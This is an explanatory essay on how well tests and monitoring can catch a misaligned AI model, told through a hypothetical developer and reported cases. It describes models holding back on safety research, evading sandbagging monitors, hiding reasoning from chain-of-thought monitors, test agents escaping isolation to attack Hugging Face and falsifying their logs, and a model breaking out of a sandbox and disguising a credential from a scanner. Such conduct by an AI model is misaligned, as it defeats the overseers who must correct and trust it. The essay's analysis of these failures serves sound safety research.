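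A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The guess may not have caused the whole difference, because some scenarios may have made both the purpose and the right action clearer. Hsu and Arnesen also warn that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the test was still useful for comparing models, since those that did better on it tended to do better in real use.

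AISI had a similar problem interpreting bad behaviour. It gave Astra difficult cyber tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to get malicious code into open-source software. That fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

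Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger in real use. AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra behaves this way. But it points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their task. A model that is careless in simulations is therefore dangerous if it can mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

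### Deliberate underperformance

When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. This shows what Astra can do when instructed. A later finding concerns something it did without being told to.

In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, it added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. To check, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6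 Astra 异常行为*. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on both.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. It favours excessive caution as the explanation, because the gap grew by half when OpenAI told the model to be careful and almost disappeared when OpenAI excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI can't rule out motives that the model didn't write down. Whatever the motive, a tester relying on Astra's work could have concluded that a method was impossible when the model had held back. thezvi notes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

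Paired tasks are a promising way to detect a model that holds back on tests, because testers need only two tasks that should be equally hard and don't need to know the model's true ability. The method can't detect a model that holds back equally on both tasks.

### Testing and fixing until the model passes

When a model fails a test, developers usually change the training and test again, which makes passing the final test less informative.

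Suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing Calder's test. Each time it fails, Calder makes a change that leaves the misalignment in place but gives the model another independent 20% chance. Over ten attempts, the model will pass at least once about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and an aligned model almost certainly will too. Someone who hears only that the model eventually passed should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 9%, whereas a pass on the first attempt would lower it to 2.3%. To interpret the pass, they would need to know how many attempts it took.

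Changes to training can also teach the model to recognise the test. Calder would see the failures disappear whether a change fixed the problem or only hid it, and might keep one that only hid it. In the 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, training against covert behaviour reduced it in OpenAI's o3 from 13.0% to 0.4% of test runs, while the share of runs in which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers thought that greater awareness of being tested probably caused part of the improvement. A rise of 2.2 percentage points can't account for a fall of 12.6, so the training either changed the behaviour itself or increased awareness that the model didn't express. A commenter on *Stress testing deliberative alignment*, a post about the study, expects misbehaviour on test sets to fall to 0% over time by default, without developers fixing the underlying problem.

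*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* accuses OpenAI of this kind of "whack-a-mole" training. It argues that Astra received far fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for serious misbehaviour, but almost exactly as many for minor misbehaviour. OpenAI's published figures don't support the second claim, because minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, a reduction of about 30%.

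OpenAI can also partly answer the broader charge, because it built some of its tests after it finished training Astra. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round warnings in 64% of runs at maximum effort and Astra in 19%. OpenAI can't have trained Astra to pass a test that didn't exist yet, so Astra's lower rate is some evidence of a real improvement. But a model that had learned to recognise tests in general might also do well on new ones.

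Outsiders usually can't see how closely a developer's training follows its tests. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* wants third parties to confirm that Anthropic isn't training against its alignment tests. Calder could reduce the problem by keeping some tests from the people who train the model, but each of these tests would lose some of its value every time Calder changed the model in response to it.

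### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and adds realistic infrastructure, though the company doesn't expect to rely on this alone. Igor Ivanov, who designed the LURE alignment tests, says he made similar tests indistinguishable from real usage data. He argues that it is fine for models to always suspect a test, as long as they can't tell tests from real use. This seems right if suspicion makes a model careful, but AISI has warned about models that mistake real systems for simulations, which is a reason to check that it does.

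Williams and colleagues built tests from real ChatGPT conversations. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a message from the user and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies contained each kind of misbehaviour. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.12% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

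The method predicts how often a model will misbehave after release, so the researchers could compare its predictions with what happened. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The worst underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predictions were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were usually more accurate where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Like any test on a limited sample, the method can miss very rare failures.

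Work with software tools is harder to simulate, because a new model may take actions that the original model never took. Williams and colleagues had another model generate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. For GPT-5.5, a judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time (50% would be chance). With Astra and a different judge, the figure was 42.6%. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic from a mix of other models. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, and that newer models may recognise an environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to earlier ones.

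### Reading and suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's internal activity. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish the activity recorded on test prompts from that recorded on ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked to some degree in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe could therefore reveal awareness that a model doesn't write down. But this accuracy is too low to rule out awareness in a single run, and the probe doesn't show whether awareness changed the model's behaviour.

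Researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with tests and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on what Anthropic suppressed, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. If those figures are right, the ordinary test missed some misbehaviour, though not much.

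In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne reports from notes on Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model behaved better than two earlier Claude models did without it.

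Altering a model's internal activity can also damage it, so a rise in bad behaviour might come from the damage. Anthropic checked for this by comparing the effects with those of random changes. In a discussion on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one participant expects that controls which reduce the model's performance by the same amount would settle the question. Another objection in the discussion, a practical one, is that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment tests with awareness suppressed. A clean result from such a rerun would be stronger evidence than an ordinary pass, but only to the extent that the suppression had worked. If the model could still recognise the tests in a way the researchers hadn't found, *q* could be as high as before.

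## What monitoring can catch, and how quickly

If Calder's tests don't reveal that its model is misaligned, the monitoring team has to catch the model while it works. The team can stop a harmful act only if a monitor is watching the session where it happens (coverage), the monitor flags the act as harmful (detection), and a person or program intervenes before the act does damage (response).

### Coverage, detection and response

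The chance that Calder stops a harmful act is the product of three shares:

coverage × detection × response

Coverage is the share of harmful acts that happen where a monitor is watching. Detection is the share of those acts that the monitor recognises, and response is the share of recognised acts that someone stops in time. The share of all harmful acts that Calder stops is the product of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. With coverage of 90%, detection of 99% and response of 80%, Calder would stop about 71% of harmful acts. Perfect detection would raise that only to 72%, while a response that always came in time would raise it to 89%.

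A guarantee would need a lower bound on each share. Calder can bound detection by staging violations. If its monitor catches 300 out of 300, the rule of three puts the miss rate below about 1%, provided that real violations look like the staged ones. Calder can time its response in unannounced drills. Coverage is harder to bound, because Calder can count the sessions it monitors but doesn't know how many harmful acts happen in the others. Monitoring 90% of sessions could cover far less than 90% of the danger if the remaining 10% are experiments in which models have powerful tools and few restrictions.

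OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company monitors all external use in which Astra works with software tools, and has a similar system for internal use. Monitoring seems to be much less common among organisations that use AI systems. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitored their AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Developers cannot monitor the private use of models whose weights anyone can download.

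Even an excellent monitor gives almost no protection against harm that occurs before Calder can respond, so Calder has to check some actions in advance. Codex has a mode called auto-review, in which a second model reads any action that needs extra permissions and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. The speed of the response no longer matters for actions the reviewer recognises as dangerous. However, every checked action has to wait for the reviewer, which will sometimes block legitimate work.

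### Ten dangerous sessions in ten million

Suppose people hold 10 million sessions a day with Calder's released model, and ten of those sessions are dangerous. Also suppose Calder's monitor catches 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be very good performance.

| | Sessions per day | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999,990 | about 10,000 |

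Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the monitor classifies about 99.9% of sessions correctly. This is a base-rate problem. Harmless sessions outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones.

If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, 10,000 alarms a day take about 1,670 hours to check. That would require about 208 reviewers working a full day, every day of the week. Each would check 48 alarms a day and see a real one about once in 21 working days. After a thousand false alarms, a reviewer could easily dismiss the real one.

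Calder could raise the monitor's threshold for flagging a session. Suppose it then flagged only 100 harmless sessions a day but caught just six of the ten dangerous ones. Two or three people could check all the alarms, but four dangerous sessions a day would go unflagged. For half of the alarms to be real while the monitor still caught as many dangerous sessions as before, it would have to flag only about one in a million harmless sessions.

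The same monitor's alarms are much more reliable where danger is more common. If Calder runs 10,000 experimental sessions a day inside the company and ten are dangerous, the monitor raises about ten false alarms and ten real ones, and one person could check them all in a morning. The base-rate problem therefore seriously hinders monitoring of the public's use of a model, but it doesn't justify leaving a small number of risky experiments unmonitored.

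Decoys also produce alarms that are mostly real. SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff, recommends planting fake credentials and systems because AI agents cannot easily tell them from genuine ones. A harmless session has little reason to use a fake password, so an alarm from a decoy deserves immediate attention. Ordinary alarms are often weaker. According to SANS, no early probe in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face was suspicious enough on its own for anyone to escalate it.

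### Letting other models sort the alarms

Developers use AI models to sort alarms before people see them, as OpenAI does in its layered system. Suppose Calder's sorting model dismisses 99% of false alarms and keeps 95% of real ones. People then receive about 100 false alarms and nine real ones a day. Their workload is the same as with the stricter monitor, but the system catches three more dangerous sessions.

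This calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that half of the false alarms come from legitimate security work that looks like an attack to both models. The sorting model then passes on about 5,000 of these alarms, and Calder needs around 105 reviewers. Shared misses are more dangerous than shared false alarms. If Calder adds a second monitor and each one independently misses 1% of dangerous sessions, both will miss only one in 10,000. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, both will miss the same one in 100. Calder can measure the overlap by staging violations and recording which ones each monitor misses, but only for violations that its staff can think of.

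Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, first noticed that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems in July 2026 when language models sorting its security signals linked several of them together. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken people days.

The investigators who studied the same attack from OpenAI's side found their AI helpers less reliable. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. One agent overlooked a large amount of data,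 and another made up differences between two datasets.

METR also found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look innocuous. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second Sol agent review the case, and it made the error worse by answering that the first agent may have overstated the problem, since the attacker had approval from the other agents.

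These agents were reconstructing an attack after the event, so their error rates may not carry over to live monitoring. METR also notes that people could not have done the work in the time available. But a reviewer that sympathises with the agent under review is likely to dismiss real alarms, and Sol was further disqualified as a reviewer because it was one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR found no case of Sol lying about what it read, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed one.

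### Reading the chain of thought

A model's actions often don't reveal what it is trying to do. Downloading a file from another company's server could be routine or theft, and the difference may appear only in the chain of thought. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that this makes written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author.

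Written reasoning is informative partly because models need it. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or word fragment it writes, so to work through a problem with many dependent steps, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, as a person does long division on paper. A plan too complicated to form in one step is therefore likely to leave traces in the text. Models also write out simple plans they could form without writing, but further training can change this tendency.

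Training can easily remove the part of the chain of thought that is useful for monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose Calder's grader reads the chain of thought and lowers the score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can raise its score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. The grader can't distinguish the two, so training rewards both, and Calder may end up with a model that cheats as often as before but no longer mentions it.

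Developers who want to keep the chain of thought informative therefore try to hide it from their graders, which means giving up an obvious way to train bad intentions out of a model. They also have to avoid training against the monitor later. If Calder's monitor finds a problem in the reasoning and staff retrain the model until the monitor stops flagging it, they put the same pressure on the reasoning as a grader would, only more slowly.

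The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence that this restraint works. Many of them tried to deceive the automated scorer of their test and worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but they discussed the deception openly in their chains of thought. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, but also offers other explanations, such as what the agents had read about how the test worked.

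Another threat to monitoring comes from models that need to write out less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, a design in which the model runs the same layers several times before it writes the next piece of text, so more of its reasoning can happen without words. The experts Fortune spoke to were worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict or catch a model's behaviour from what it observes.

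OpenAI's own tests show that monitorability fell with its new model, Astra. The *Safety overview* reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded, both on sabotage tasks and when underperforming on purpose. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

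OpenAI gives two reasons for not treating this as an emergency. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to, and Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol on the company's alignment tests. OpenAI also found no sign of steganography, in which a model hides its real reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Without steganography, Astra should be able to hide only reasoning that it can do with little writing. This is somewhat reassuring about attacks that take days of planning, but less so about simple acts such as deleting a database or leaving a small flaw in a program, which may need hardly any reasoning.

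Falling monitorability also makes good monitoring results harder to interpret. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol on simulated coding tasks. Suppose Sol had misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor had flagged 80 of them by reading its reasoning. If Astra misbehaved just as often but its reasoning revealed this half as often, the monitor would flag only 40. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, such as tests in which a model's actions show whether it ignored a warning, so lower monitorability probably isn't the whole explanation. But a developer can't conclude from fewer flags that misbehaviour has fallen unless it knows that its monitor still catches the same share.

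*Astra Is Hard To Monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate for the purposes developers now use it for. A drop between two models is weak evidence for such a confident forecast, but the causes of the drop are unlikely to go away by themselves. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

### The Hugging Face incident

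In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a safety test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyber attacks. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments, but about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

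The test's design contributed to the incident, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as searching for the solutions, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. The two accounts differ even though the investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

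OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack began:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test; the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, staff find that agents have taken control of it, and they shut it down for repair |
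| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another security alert; OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

The weakest point in coverage was the chain of thought. OpenAI had monitors that read it, but they concentrated on employees' use of models for coding and left out research runs like this one. Nobody was reading the agents' plans, although they were recorded in plain language. The base-rate problem can't explain this gap, because the 1,200 agents on the message board were at least 1% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, compared with one in a million in Calder's public sessions.

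Conventional security monitoring covered the test and detected trouble two weeks before the attack. The response failed on 27 June, when staff correctly traced the activity to the agents but let them continue. Their decision is understandable, because an agent probing a network during a hacking test looks a lot like an agent doing its job. The response on 5 July was stronger, but the people leading it didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered, and the tests resumed within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

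OpenAI got the alert that led it to the right conclusion just over eight days after the attack began. On 11 July, an agent made the first successful move against Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. By 04:38 it had obtained internal information, and by 05:04 other agents could find working credentials on the message board. A response within an hour would have been too late to prevent that first theft, but in time to prevent nearly all of the two days of intrusion that followed.

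OpenAI was slower than that even after the alert on 19 July, which came at 12:03. Staff didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents with that kind of access might be able to interfere with the monitoring itself, in which case a slow response could also reduce what the developer can detect next.

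Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack on its own systems a week before OpenAI knew about it. It had delays too, as the attack spread over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day. When its staff sent the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. If Calder automatically blocked everything that set off its 10,000 daily false alarms, some of the people it locked out would be defenders too.

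### Whether the records were accurate

Monitoring depends on an accurate record of a model's actions, and some of the agents managed to falsify theirs. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined had entries altered to show a different action from the one the agent had taken. All the alterations it found were small and obvious experiments. METR looked for subtler ones and found none, though it warns that these would be designed to be hard to detect.

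OpenAI's account is more reassuring. The company reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR, however, found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two statements may refer to different runs or logs, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Either way, Calder would be unwise to rely on records that its model could change. A separate log of network traffic, for example, would show that a model had contacted another company even if the model's transcript didn't.

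### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It has isolated risky experiments more strictly, with separate layers of protection so that one failure doesn't expose everything. It is also building software to stop a whole class of tests quickly, and to end a test automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert.

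OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also ran auto-review on a sample of the agents' transcripts and found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. If it had blocked those actions, the agents would probably not have got far, because a multi-step attack fails if any essential step fails.

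Both claims are plausible, but they come from OpenAI alone, because its agreement with METR left the effectiveness of safeguards out of METR's investigation. OpenAI also improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, so catching the same incident again is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. The agents in July had openly described their plans, so a monitor that works on them may work less well on a model like Astra, which reveals less in its reasoning.

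An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Of the changes, the 30-minute rule addresses this most directly. It requires staff to pause anything they can't show to be a false alarm within half an hour. On 27 June, staff had an explanation for the alert and continued because of it. Under the new rule, that explanation wouldn't have been enough, because the alarm was real. The rule will also interrupt a lot of harmless research, since half an hour is often too short to prove that nothing is wrong. It will keep working only if OpenAI accepts those interruptions.

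## What a safe record at one level of autonomy shows about the next

Calder's model has worked inside the company for several months on tasks of up to four hours, and the monitoring team has recorded no serious harm. Calder now wants to let it run for five days at a time and install software without asking. Calder's managers cite the clean record in support, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the two levels of autonomy differ.

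### What makes up a level of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment from a distance, and the car industry has a similar scale for self-driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what is left for the user to do:

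| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs a consequential action signed off |
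| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

The level is a design choice, so a developer can hold a very capable model at level 1. Risk also depends on the agent's permissions and the length of its tasks. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent whose only tool is a calculator could run unsupervised all day and do little damage. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) includes a scale from METR that runs from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a day. A full description of a level therefore covers the agent's permissions, the length of its tasks and the human's role. Calder's plan changes all three at once, so if something goes wrong, its staff will find it hard to tell which change caused it.

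Some steps up in autonomy matter much more than others. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels for programming agents and singles out two of the steps between them. At one, the agent starts running commands as well as proposing them, so a mistake can affect the programmer's machine. At the other, people stop approving each action and review only the finished work, so a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

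Developers also widen access in two ways. A staged public release lets more people use the model, perhaps starting with a few vetted organisations, while staged internal use lets the model do more inside the company. A developer can be very cautious about public release while expanding internal use quickly.

### The argument for taking the next step

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, recommend reducing human involvement as agents demonstrate reliable performance. They illustrate their framework with an email agent but don't test it. Written out in full, the argument for graduated autonomy goes like this:

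1. The system was safe at its current level.
2. The next level is similar enough for that record to apply.
3. If the system fails at the next level, people will notice and be able to repair the harm.
4. Therefore the developer should go ahead.

Companies promote employees on much the same reasoning. The argument can still hold if its premises are somewhat weak. If failures at the next level would be obvious and easy to undo, Calder can treat the step as an experiment, even if the new work is quite different. If the new work is almost identical to the old, Calder has less need to rely on repair. The argument is much weaker when the work is different and the failures are hard to see or undo.

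### How much a few hundred clean operations prove

*Safe-SDL* (2026) is a safety framework for laboratories in which an AI system plans experiments and robots carry them out. It gives an unusually specific rule for when a system can be given more autonomy. A system can move from continuous human monitoring to working alone within strict limits after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. After an incident, it automatically drops back a level and can advance again only once staff have found the cause and verified a fix.

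If a system completes 300 operations without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. That may be enough for a robot that occasionally spills a sample, but the limit is far too high for one that could cause an explosion. The requirement to find and fix the cause of each incident also matters, because without it an unreliable system could pass through repeated attempts. If staff simply restarted the count after each incident, a system that failed 1% of the time would take about 1,940 operations on average to reach 300 in a row without a failure, and it would fail about 19 times before then.

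*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, applied the same method to self-driving cars. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. AI developers replace their models every few months, and strictly speaking, each new model's record starts from zero.

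A clean record may also be partly due to human reviewers. Suppose Calder's model proposes a dangerous action in one task out of 1,000, and reviewers stop nine out of ten of these. Harm then occurs in one task out of 10,000. If Calder removes the reviewers, harm becomes ten times as common even though the model hasn't changed. Calder would get a better estimate of the risk without reviewers by counting every dangerous action the model proposed, including those that reviewers stopped, though this count would still miss any that nobody recognised.

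### Why the next level is a different situation

Even if Calder knew the failure rate on four-hour tasks exactly, five-day tasks would be riskier simply because they are longer. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of a serious failure in every four hours of work. A five-day run contains thirty such periods, so its chance of at least one failure is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). This assumes a constant risk per hour, but the risk probably rises, because models get worse at remembering their instructions over long runs and small mistakes can compound.

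New permissions expose the model to decisions it has never had to make. A model that can't install software has never had to judge whether a package is genuine, so its record contains no evidence of how well it would do so. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse whenever the agent's tools or environment changed, and the developer would have to reapply. This rule is sensible, though it would be demanding for developers who add tools every week.

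A more capable model can also make old evidence about the safeguards misleading. When OpenAI gave staff limited access to its long-horizon model, the model published a result on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to post only to an internal channel. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness and found one. Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of barrier, so the sandbox's good record was partly due to their lack of persistence.

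In another case, the model disguised a credential so that an automatic scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A record of approved individual actions is therefore weak evidence that long runs are safe.

Calder could collect experience faster by running many copies of the model, but copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies, each doing one task a day, and on 1% of days something in a shared tool or document causes all of them to fail. There is a 55% chance that no such day occurs in the first 60. Calder would then have a record of 60,000 tasks without a failure, and if it treated them as independent, it would put the failure rate below one in 20,000, when the true rate is one in 100.

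That many failures may be much harder to repair if they happen at once than if they are spread over several months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the same concern about society as a whole, where failures could become correlated if essential institutions came to depend on the same models.

### When approval becomes routine

At level 4 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user's approval is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. But people who approve hundreds of harmless actions tend to stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

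The most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are for safe commands, so that rate alone doesn't prove users are careless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, so they are clearly willing to refuse when they stop to think.

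Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, a rate at which an approver is in practice not much more than an observer.

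The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Human reviewers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

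Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if its effects aren't visible in the request. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. One command was supposed to deploy a project but also overwrote its source code, and the other was supposed to update a database but also deleted three tables. It proposes running each command in a sandbox first and showing the approver what changed. This took about three seconds per decision, roughly as long as approval without the extra evidence.

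Some systems nevertheless ask for approval less often when users approve most requests. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a programming agent that relaxes one of its checks, for low-risk plans only, when a simulated user approves 95% of requests. The approval rate is reasonable evidence of what the user prefers, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. The average Claude Code user already exceeds that threshold, approving 97% of requests, and some users have stopped reading the requests they approve.

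### Failures that can and cannot be undone

Whether Calder can repair a failure depends on the action that caused it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human approval doesn't make an action reversible. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, the data is lost whether or not a person approved the deletion.

Most actions that agents currently take seem to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents built on the company's models and judged only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible. Claude itself made these judgements, and it looked at each action separately, so it would have missed harm that comes from a sequence of actions.

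OpenAI's long-horizon model provides a mild example of an action that nobody could undo. The model published a result, and OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other participants in the same public competition had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries built on it. This did no obvious damage because the result was a useful training technique, but a stolen password or a weapon design would have been just as hard to recall.

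In some settings a developer can prevent irreversible harm without relying on the model's record. *Safe-SDL* recommends a kind of controller that overrides the AI system as it approaches a physical limit. Suppose a chemical reactor must stay below 150°C. The controller might let the gap between the current temperature and 150°C shrink by at most a tenth of its current size per minute. At 140°C the temperature could then rise by at most 1°C per minute, and at 149°C by at most 0.1°C. If the AI system requests more heat than the rule allows, the controller supplies the most the rule allows.

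The temperature is then mathematically guaranteed never to pass 150°C, provided that the sensors are accurate, the controller has a correct model of the reactor and the cooling is strong enough. This guarantee holds from the first experiment, whatever the AI system tries to do. Nobody can write an equally simple formula for "does no serious harm on the internet". Calder can set narrower limits, such as blocking all connections to outside computers, but a software barrier may contain flaws that a model can find if it keeps trying.

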